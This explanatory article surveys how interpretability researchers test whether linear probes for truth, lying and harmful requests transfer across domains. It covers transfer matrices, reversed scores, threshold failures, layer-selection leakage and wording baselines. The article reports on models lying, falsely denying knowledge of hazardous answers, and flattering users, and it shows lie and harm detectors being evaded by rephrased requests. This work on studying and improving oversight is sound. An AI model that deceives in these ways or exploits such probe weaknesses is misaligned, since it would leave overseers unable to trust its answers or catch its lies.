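# Testing whether interpretability findings generalize across concept domains

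## What is an interpretability finding, and what would it mean for it to hold generally?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, in recent years mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model's rules for choosing words come from training, which adjusts billions of numerical parameters, rather than from a programmer. Engineers can look up every parameter, but the numbers alone explain very little. Interpretability researchers look for structure that a person can understand in the parameters and in the intermediate results that the model computes with them.

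Many interpretability findings have the same form. Researchers collect two contrasting groups of examples, such as true and false statements, or requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. They run the model on both groups and look for a pattern in its intermediate results that separates them. If they find one, they report that the model represents truth, or refusal, along a certain direction.

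Researchers find the pattern in particular examples but usually report it as a finding about truth or refusal in general. This difference matters in practice because someone who wants a lie detector for language models will want to use it where nobody knows the right answer, and those cases are, almost by definition, unlike the ones used to build it.

### Activations and layers

A model first cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model should give "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

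Each layer does two things. An operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network, the feed-forward block, then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next in a form that amounts to

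xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + A(xₗ) + F(xₗ + A(xₗ))

where A stands for attention and F for the feed-forward block. The running sum x is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the experiments of Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. Because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, researchers usually take the activation at the last token, which can draw on the whole statement. One statement, at one layer, thereby becomes a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

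### Deriving a truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) provides a widely used set of true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". Four of these statements are enough to show how to derive a direction from their activations, if we pretend that activations have only two dimensions. In the invented numbers below, a statement's truth moves its activation by 1 along the first axis, and the fame of the city, which is unrelated to truth, moves it by 1 along both axes.

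| Statement | Label | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| The city of Dortmund is in Germany. | true | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| The city of Tokyo is in Poland. | false | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| The city of Łódź is in Canada. | false | (−2, −1) | −4 | −1 |

The simplest method is the difference in means. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

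θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The averages here are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so θ = (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth axis. To score a statement, take the dot product of its activation with θ (multiply the coordinates pairwise and add up). Turning scores into verdicts also requires a threshold, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) places halfway between the scores of the two averages. In the toy case the threshold is 0. Paris and Łódź are classified correctly, but Dortmund and Tokyo both land on the threshold because fame has shifted their scores.

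Logistic regression looks for a vector w that makes the following formula fit the labels as well as possible:

p(true) = σ(w · h), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, and the function σ maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w so that true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. Poulis and colleagues use this version after subtracting the average activation from every point, and they call w the truth direction of the layer. On the four statements, training produces the direction (1, −1). Fame raises both coordinates equally, so subtracting one from the other cancels its effect, and this direction classifies all four statements correctly.

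A classifier built with either logistic regression or the difference in means is a probe. The two methods have given different directions from the same data, with logistic regression classifying better but pointing away from the truth axis. Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression, which tilts its direction to avoid interference when a second feature overlaps with the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference between class averages may not be what separates the classes best. On real models the gap in accuracy is often modest. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression was among the most accurate probes and the difference in means did reasonably well.

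### Scores, angles and interventions

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. In the table, (1, −1) ranks all four pairs correctly and scores 1. The difference in means gets three pairs right and ties on one, which counts half, so it scores 0.875. A score below 0.5 means that the probe ranks false statements above true ones more often than the reverse. When Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on plain city statements at layers 4 to 10 and applied them to negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the AUROC fell to about 0, which means the probes still separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels swapped.

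The toy case also shows why a good score on the original examples is weak evidence of a good score on other topics. Suppose that in a new topic truth still moves the activation by 1 along the first axis, while a different irrelevant feature moves it by 3 along the second axis only. The score of the direction (1, −1) drops from 1 to 0.75, because the correction that cancelled fame makes the direction sensitive to the new feature. The score of the difference in means rises to 1. Other invented numbers would favour logistic regression, but its correction would still be fitted to the irrelevant variation in the training examples. Marks and Tegmark handle this by adding a similar correction to their difference-in-means probe only when they test on data like the training data.

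Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of their length:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The two directions in the table have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

Probing is only observational, so researchers intervene while the model runs to find out whether a direction matters to its behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, changing h to h + αv, and the researcher looks at how the output changes. Ablation replaces either the part of the activation that lies along v or the output of a whole component with zero or an average value.

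Researchers also look for directions without starting from a labelled concept. Models seem to store more features in an activation than it has dimensions, by using nearly perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to separate these features. It approximates each activation as a weighted sum h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the d's are directions from a learned dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the weights f, so that only a few features are active at once. A researcher can then ablate a feature by subtracting its term from the sum.

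### What a generality claim covers

Researchers derive every finding of this kind from a concept set, which consists of positive and negative examples of the concept. A domain is a class of examples that share a topic, task, form or variety of the concept. A generality claim extends the finding to a whole class of domains, including untested ones. "This direction separates true from false statements about where cities are" is a modest generality claim that covers cities outside the concept set. "This direction represents truth" is a much broader claim, since it also covers statements about other topics, such as arithmetic and organic chemistry.

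Several things can change between the examples and the class. The most obvious is topic, which Marks and Tegmark vary by going from cities to the meanings of Spanish words and the relative size of numbers. The task can change too. Placing Paris in France requires recall, whereas checking that (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 requires the model to calculate and keep an intermediate result. Wording can change while topic and task stay the same, for example through a negation, a more colloquial register, or an instruction before the statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple city statements, the truth direction they obtained was almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. The whole text can also be in another language.

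The variety of behaviour is easier to overlook, because one label can cover several behaviours. People use "deception" for lying on instruction, flattery and leaving out an awkward fact, but a model may not handle these alike. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for five types of truth worked on one another's examples, while probes trained on a dataset of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not work on any of the five.

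These changes tend to occur together. The harder tasks that Poulis and colleagues built also have longer statements, as they acknowledge, so a probe that fails on them may be failing because of the difficulty or partly because of the length. A test of generality is most informative when it changes one thing at a time, which ordinary datasets rarely allow.

A separate question is whether a finding holds in other models. A direction from one model cannot simply be reused in another. For example, a vector of 4,096 numbers cannot be added to an activation in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3,072. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, makes a similar point about attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention step. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so "head 2 of layer 4" does not identify a corresponding head in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward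 a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond. They might perform the same function (functional), appear at the same point in training (developmental), sit at a similar depth (positional), connect to other components in the same way (relational), or occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations (configurational). Trott tested some of these axes on heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine training runs for each of four small Pythia models. The heads emerged at about the same time in all the models, after roughly two billion tokens of text, but their positions varied considerably more. Two models can therefore share a mechanism along one axis while the correspondence along another is doubtful.

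### Why a label belongs to a feature and its concept set

Suppose a researcher collects honest answers from official letters and dishonest ones from chat messages. The difference in means will separate the two groups well, but the researcher would have found the same vector by looking for formality. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use honesty and formality to argue that a label always belongs to a feature together with its contrast set, their term for the examples the researcher compared. If honesty and formality vary together in those examples, the researcher cannot tell from the data which one they found, and neither more examples of the same kind nor a better probe will help. They need examples in which honesty and formality vary separately, such as formal lies and casual truths.

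The same problem is harder to fix for truth. Training a truth probe requires statements already known to be true or false, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties coincide with truth on such statements, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A direction for any of these properties would look like a truth direction.

"Paris" and "France" often occur together in text, so a true statement about a city is usually also a probable string of words. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of plain city statements and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to them. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". If a concept set contains only plain city statements, it is therefore largely unclear whether a probe has picked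 up truth or likelihood. Adding the negated statements helps distinguish the two.

They also ran the opposite experiment, training probes on text that contained no factual claims, only likely and unlikely endings. These probes accurately separated true from false translations of Spanish words, because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on that dataset. On datasets where the correlation is negative, they did worse than chance. Someone who tested only on the translations could have wrongly concluded that the probes had found a truth direction.

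### Three different claims

The claim that a model represents truth can mean several things, and interpretability papers do not always distinguish them. By Joshi and colleagues' count, roughly half the claims in a sample of these papers can be read as stronger than their evidence supports. In the weakest sense, a model represents truth if a probe trained on statements from one domain can tell true from false among new statements from that domain. A stronger claim is that a single direction separates true from false statements in every domain. A separate claim is that the model uses this direction, so that its answers depend on its activations along it.

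Herrmann and Levinstein reach much the same division from philosophy. They ask what an internal representation would need to count as something like a belief. Their criteria include accuracy, uniformity and use, and they add coherence, which requires consistent verdicts on rephrased, negated and combined statements. Uniformity is strict enough that if a model stored truth along the same line for cities and for numbers but with the sign reversed, they would count two representations. They also concede that uniformity is partly for our benefit. A model that represented truth differently for every subject would still be tracking truth in some sense, but nobody could read off its verdict on a subject without first working out how it represented truth for that subject.

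A concept can be readable in each domain without having a direction common to all of them. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements that count cities in a list, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of that length reached an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe trained on lists of two cities reached 0.57, not much better than guessing. This failure doesn't prove that no common direction exists, because each probe may have learned a direction that was good enough for its own training examples but specific to them. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their domains at once, and it did well on all of them, including sycophancy.

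Being able to read a concept from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to each. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top features. Ablating the shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent. When they repeated the test over five random samples, the gap narrowed to 10.5 percent for the shared features against 5.9 percent for the probe-only ones. The probe-only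 features therefore had some effect on the answers, but much of what the probe responded to had little.

For a finding about how a model uses a direction to hold generally, the model must use that direction across domains. A model could rely on one direction when it judges statements about cities and on something else when it does arithmetic, and an intervention on cities alone would not reveal the difference. Marks and Tegmark tested this by deriving directions from city statements and adding them to activations while the model judged Spanish translations. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from the difference in means scored 0.77 and the one from logistic regression scored 0.13, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B,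 the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

In the same experiment, the difference in means between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 in the smaller model, even though it is not a truth direction by any ordinary standard. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because truth and probability match closely in the translations, but they list the result among those they could not explain. A direction can change a model's true-or-false answers almost as strongly as one derived from true and false statements and still be a poor guide to which statements are true, so that effect alone does not justify labeling it a truth direction.

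## How is transfer from one domain to another measured?

The standard way to test whether a finding generalizes is to train a probe on one domain and score it on another. Success on one pair of domains is weak evidence about other pairs, so researchers usually train a probe on each of several domains and test every probe on all of them.

### Filling in a transfer matrix

The first step is to choose the domains, and the result depends heavily on how different they are. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about geography, science or history each scored a perfect 1.000 on the other two topics, but the examples may have shared a surface structure that the probes detected instead of deception.

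The researcher then splits each domain into training and test examples, trains one probe per domain, and scores every probe on the test examples of every domain. The scores go into a transfer matrix, with training domains as rows and test domains as columns. The diagonal holds each probe's score on new examples from its own domain, and the other entries measure transfer.

When domains share content, the training and test sets need to be split carefully, because overlap between them can hide part of the drop in performance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto rewrote 500 medical exam questions in four writing styles and trained probes on the textbook style. On the other styles, AUROC dropped by 0.053 on average when the test set included rewritten versions of the training questions, and by 0.095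 when the probes had not seen the test questions in any style.

The scores in the following matrix are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on negated cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Arithmetic | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Negated cities | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The cities probe scores 0.98 on its own domain and 0.81 on arithmetic. A probe trained on arithmetic scores 0.85 there, only 0.04 higher, so most of the drop comes from arithmetic being harder for either probe to read. Transfer should therefore be measured down a column, by comparing the transferred probe with the one trained on the test domain. The score of the probe trained on the test domain is a reference point rather than a strict ceiling, because a probe with a small or noisy training set can score well below what the activations allow.

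Researchers often reduce the matrix to two averages, one for the diagonal and one for everything else. *TriLens* (2026), which tests hallucination detectors on four question-answering benchmarks, reports averages of 0.907 on the diagonal and 0.848 off it for its best method. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on six datasets of lies and honest answers, mostly from a benchmark called Liars' Bench. Their averages were 0.983 on the diagonal and 0.732 off it, and 6 of the 30 transfer scores were below 0.5.

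The averages can obscure large differences between pairs of domains. In the invented matrix, the cities probe does nearly as well on arithmetic as arithmetic's own probe, but the averages are 0.93 and 0.46, and the second suggests that nothing transfers. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found that their five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, with probes transferring well within each cluster and poorly between them. This finding is more useful than any single average.

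### Scores near 0.5 and scores near 0

A score near 0.5 means the probe's direction ranks the test examples no better than chance. A different probe may still be able to read the concept in that domain. In the invented matrix, the arithmetic probe scores 0.52 on negated city statements, while a probe trained on such statements scores 0.97.

A score near 0.5 can also arise when a test domain mixes two kinds of example that the probe ranks in opposite directions. If someone pooled the plain and negated city statements into one test set, the cities probe would rank the plain ones almost perfectly and the negated ones almost perfectly backwards. Its overall score would be close to 0.5, so the pooled domain would wrongly appear to contain no signal for this probe.

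A score near 0 means that the signal is present but reversed, as when Poulis and colleagues applied their probes to negated statements. Their cities probe scored 0.06 on negated cities, and flipping its sign would raise that to 0.94. However, knowing that the sign needs flipping requires some labelled examples from the new domain. Until its sign is flipped, a reversed lie detector does worse than chance, because it tends to flag honest answers and pass lies.

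Sometimes the reversal is easy to explain. In one dataset from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the model is told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violates the instruction and is labeled as the lie. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. If it had learned only factual truth, it would have scored near 0, so it presumably learned something else as well.

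In other cases the reversal depends on the layer. In Al Zami and colleagues' hardest dataset, nearly all the lies are replies in which the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive statements scored 0.109 on this dataset at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, with the same training recipe. Someone who tested only one of these layers would report either a reversed signal or a very good detector.

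A random direction scores 0.5 only on average. On the same dataset at layer 40, the top 2.5 percent of 1,000 random directions scored about 0.926 or higher. A single high or low entry in a transfer matrix can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

### Good rankings with bad thresholds

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that on city statements a probe gives true statements scores around 2 and false ones around −2, with the threshold at 0. On arithmetic statements, something unrelated to truth, such as the presence of digits, raises every score by 5. True statements now score around 7 and false ones around 3. The ranking is still perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but the probe classifies every statement as true and gets half of them wrong.

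This happened to the layer-40 probe that scored 0.936 on the hazardous-knowledge dataset. Al Zami and colleagues used the benchmark's threshold, at which a detector flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions, and the probe flagged none of the dataset's 139 lies. In the medical experiments, the best cutoff for one model's probe, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.04 in one writing style to 1.00 in another.

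Al Zami and colleagues found that setting a new threshold in each domain, which requires honest examples from that domain but no lies, helped only a little. Averaged over five datasets, the probe caught 28 percent of lies at the original threshold and 32 percent when they set the threshold to flag 1 percent of each dataset's honest answers. AUROC counts all pairs of lies and honest answers equally, but the share of lies caught under a strict limit on false alarms depends on the few honest answers with the most suspicious scores. A probe can rank most pairs correctly and still score those few honest answers above most of the lies.

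### Pairwise, leave-one-out and joint training

The matrix above shows a pairwise design, in which each probe is trained on one domain and tested on another. Success is strong evidence that the probe learned something the two domains share, but failure is ambiguous because the probe may have missed a shared direction.

A leave-one-out design trains a probe on all the domains except one and tests it on the one left out. Features that predict the label in only one training domain become less useful, so the probe is more likely to rely on features the domains share. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five datasets and tested them on the sixth, the average score was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Without the hazardous-knowledge dataset, the averages were 0.915 and 0.758. Of the designs, this one most closely resembles training a probe on every kind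 of lie one can think of and then using it on a new kind.

The result still depends on which domains the researcher leaves out, so a single split can be misleading when there are few domains. Mishra and colleagues randomly split 15 medical specialties into 7 for training and 8 for testing, and repeated this five times. The average drop across four models was only 0.031, but for Llama-3-8B the drop ranged from 0.010 to 0.120 depending on the split. For Gemma-3-4B, one split produced a drop of 0.094 and another produced a gain of 0.058.

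Joint training puts examples from every domain, including the test domain, into the training set, so only the test examples are new. This design tests whether a probe can use the same direction to detect the concept in every domain. A good score, like that of the joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, shows that it can for the domains tested, but doesn't show how the probe would do on another domain.

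Joint training also helps explain why a probe loses accuracy. When Mishra and colleagues trained on an equal mix of all four writing styles, scores on the three non-textbook styles rose by 0.061 on average, and scores on the textbook style fell by at most 0.03. A good part of the original drop therefore came from the narrow training set.

The three designs can produce very different results for the same domain. In the invented example, suppose a probe trained on cities and arithmetic together scores 0.20 on negated cities, while a probe trained on all three domains scores 0.94. Then one direction separates true statements from false ones in all three domains, but training without negated statements doesn't find it. Reporting only the 0.94 as evidence of "generalization" would mislead anyone planning to use the probe on a fourth domain.

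A probe trained jointly on several domains may also score well by combining unrelated directions, so a good joint score alone does not show that the domains share one. If truth moves activations along the first axis in one domain and along the second axis in another, with little other variation, the direction (1, 1) classifies both domains well even though it is the sum of two unrelated directions. Activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for such sums. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* raises this as one possible explanation of why its general directions are readable but do not steer the model towards correct answers.

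### Choosing the layer without looking at the test domain

A researcher must choose which layer to probe, and large models have dozens. If the researcher computes the transfer score at every layer and reports the best one, the test domain is no longer held out, because its labels determined which probe was reported. Some of that layer's advantage will be luck. The rest may be real, but someone working with an unlabelled domain would have no way to identify that layer.

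When Mishra and colleagues picked one layer per model by its average score over all four writing styles, the drop from textbook to the other styles was 0.080, compared with 0.160 when they picked the layer by its textbook score alone. Their headline figure of 0.095 comes from choosing the best layer separately for each style, so it too understates the drop a user could expect from a probe developed only on textbook questions.

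The effect can be much larger. Al Zami and colleagues chose the middle layer in advance as their main one. At that layer in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a direction they derived from the model playing deceptive and honest characters scored below 0.5 on transfer. It reached 0.852 at a later layer, but they found that layer only by looking at the results, and they label it as chosen that way. The later layer may well be the better choice for future work, though confirming this would take new datasets.

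*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is a milder case. Its main experiments use layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers chose this layer based on transfer scores among their datasets of basic truth types, so the high scores among those types are somewhat optimistic. They did not use the other datasets, such as sycophancy, to choose the layer.

The leak is easy to avoid by choosing the layer using only training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses it by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and scoring on the rest. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) has several training domains. It fits a difference in means on 70 percent of the questions in each domain, computes the AUROC on the remaining 30 percent, and picks the layer with the highest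 average. It then uses that layer for every test on the held-out domain.

Both procedures favor layers that do well within the training domains, which may not be the ones that transfer best. With three or more domains, a researcher could instead choose the layer that transfers best among the training domains and keep the last domain out of the selection. The same precautions apply to choosing the sign of the direction, the token position and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights in the probe), since each of these choices could also be fitted to the test domain.

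### Predicting transfer from the angle between probes

Cosine similarity between probes predicts the entries of the transfer matrix rather poorly, even though probes that point in similar directions should work on each other's domains. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites a correlation of only 0.59 between cosine similarity and transfer, found by Azizian and colleagues. The ordinary cosine predicts transfer poorly in the paper's own data because it was near zero for most pairs of domains, whether or not they transferred well. Probes for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical statements, while probes for sycophancy scored 0.60 on definitional ones.

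Each Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation in these datasets lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still rank the examples the same way. The ordinary cosine between two probes counts all dimensions equally, so it mostly reflects these irrelevant differences.

The covariance-weighted cosine, or Mahalanobis cosine similarity, corrects for this:

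cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv))

Here u is the probe from the training domain, v is a probe trained on the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test domain's activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The formula equals the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples.

Take the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Now suppose that in the test domain the first coordinate has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted cosine is

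(9 · 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 · (−1)) / (√10 · √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

The two probes differ only on the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so they rank most examples in much the same order. In another test domain, the variances might be 1 and 9. The weighted cosine of the same two directions would then be −0.8, and the probes would rank most examples in opposite orders. No measure that uses only the directions could distinguish these cases.

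Across all pairs of datasets, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the weighted cosine predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that is explained by a straight-line fit on another. The researchers also ran simulations with five artificial distributions of activations, including some with heavy tails and skew. For each distribution, they trained a probe, constructed other probes at various angles to it, and scored them all on the same data. R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the weighted cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary one.

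*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the result to three models, several layers, and datasets on gender classification and general language tasks. The weighted cosine's R² was at least 0.93 throughout, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.06. The covariance and the reference probe came from one half of the test domain's data and the AUROC from the other half, so overfitting to shared examples does not explain the fit.

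They also worked out why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let s be the distance between the average scores of the positive and negative test examples, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution and the groups are equally large, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the best possible direction separates the groups very well, the weighted cosine is approximately

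s / √(4 + s²)

Both quantities rise with s and then level off, at similar rates:

| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.08 | −0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

In every row, the AUROC is within about 0.01 of 0.5 + 0.59 × cosine. The same line fits the reversed scores, where the cosine is negative and the AUROC is below 0.5.

The line fits less well when these assumptions fail. Ying and colleagues found that R² fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was a difference in means, a method many interpretability papers use. In simulations, R² fell to 0.84 when the proportion of positive examples varied between tasks, with some tasks extremely imbalanced, and to 0.67 when even the best direction separated the groups poorly.

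A more basic limitation is that the weighted cosine requires labelled data from the test domain to train the reference probe. Anyone with those labels can measure the transfer score directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a reference direction found without labels might one day replace the trained probe.

Al Zami and colleagues found that, on their own matrix, the weighted cosine had an R² of 0.82, against 0.19 for the ordinary cosine, but the plain correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels did better, at 0.93. When the reference probe is nearly perfect, its scores almost match the labels, so the weighted cosine is almost another measure of how well the transferred probe separates the two groups. An R² of 0.98 is then much less surprising, and it gives little reason to think we could predict transfer to an unlabelled domain.

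The weighted cosine is more useful for interpreting failures and for correcting a common inference from the angle between probes. Perpendicular probes can rank examples almost identically, so the angle alone does not settle whether a finding transfers. Researchers nevertheless sometimes take nearly perpendicular probes as evidence that a model represents a concept separately in each domain. For example, Poulis and colleagues obtained perpendicular truth directions with and without a question before the statement, which might seem to show separate representations.

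## When does a transfer score mislead?

A transfer score of 0.95 is worth little if the wording of the test examples gives the answer away, and a score of 0.40 can be close to the best that anyone could get from the data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore reads every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score obtainable from a restricted set of simple inputs, such as the words of a statement. The ceiling is the best score obtainable from everything the model received. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

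U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 1 when a probe reaches the ceiling, 0 when it only matches the floor, and negative when it scores below the floor. A U of zero or below gives no evidence that the activations add anything to the simple inputs.

### A drop that came from the data

Garg tested the idea on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to do meta-analysis. Each example contains the results of several studies of the same effect, and the model has to estimate the true effect. It receives each study's estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ², which measures how noisy the estimate is. The studies also differ for real, by an amount τ² that the model never sees. The right weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the model needs to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight:

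T = log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

The floor here is the R² obtainable from the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling is the R² from the variances and the estimates together. Garg generated the data and so could compute both exactly.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise outweighed the real differences between studies. In the largest model, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the model's prediction error rose twelvefold, which looks like a representation breaking down.

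| Data | Probe | Floor | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82 |

The ceiling on the probe's score had fallen even further than the score itself, because noisier estimates contain less information about τ². The probe still recovered about four fifths of what the estimates added. The model did get worse at its task, and its error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator. But that estimator is given τ², so the model could not have matched it.

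Headroom can also vanish if sampling noise is large enough, because τ² would hardly affect the weights and the variances alone would predict T almost perfectly. A probe could then score close to 1 on a model that had never inferred τ².

Reading down a column of a transfer matrix compares transferred probes with one trained on the test domain. This corrects for a rough ceiling but ignores the floor. In Garg's results for scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, the probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered similar shares of the headroom, 57 and 52 percent.

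### What the wording gives away

Garg also computed floors for published probes, including those of Marks and Tegmark, who had reported truth directions that work across datasets. For each transfer, Garg trained a decoder on only short sequences of words and characters from the source dataset, with no access to a language model, then tested it unchanged on the target dataset. The table gives accuracies, where chance is 0.50.

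| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The transfers to Spanish translations, both plain and negated, are good evidence. The probes were nearly perfect on the translations, even though wording learned from the source datasets was useless there.

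Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" is different because a rule based on wording can reverse the answers. Within each dataset, wording alone predicts truth with an accuracy of at least 0.97, since statements that begin with a high number are usually true for "larger than" and false for "smaller than". A probe that learned this rule on one dataset would get nearly every answer wrong on the other. The 13B probe's accuracy of 0.07 is about what the rule would produce, so we need not suppose that the model represents truth in opposite ways for the two comparisons. The 70B probe, at 0.55, evidently did not just follow the rule, but it was hardly better than guessing.

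The 0.35 for negated cities arose because the decoder had memorised some pairs of city and country, and that dataset repeats every pair with "not" inserted and the label flipped. A linear decoder, which is a fairer comparison for a linear probe, scored 0.47, so memorised wording doesn't obviously explain the 70B probe's 0.37. The likelihood of the text, which is negatively correlated with truth on negated statements, is at least as good an explanation.

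Cues in the text can persist when the domain changes. Published probes predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The conversations came from language models role-playing users with those attributes, and Garg's decoder achieved 0.92 to 0.98 from the words of the conversations. When Garg trained the decoder on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, it still achieved 0.76 to 0.90 on the three attributes available. A probe that transferred between those sources with an accuracy of 0.85 might therefore look general while providing no information beyond what is in the text.

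A high floor doesn't prove that the probe relies on wording, since the probe and the decoder may succeed for different reasons. Finding out requires changing the text, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did in *False Sense of Security* for probes that detect harmful requests. Their probes were over 98 percent accurate on new examples from the training datasets, where a simple classifier that counts words got between 84 and 100 percent. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them as harmless, so the probes had been relying heavily on the form of the request.

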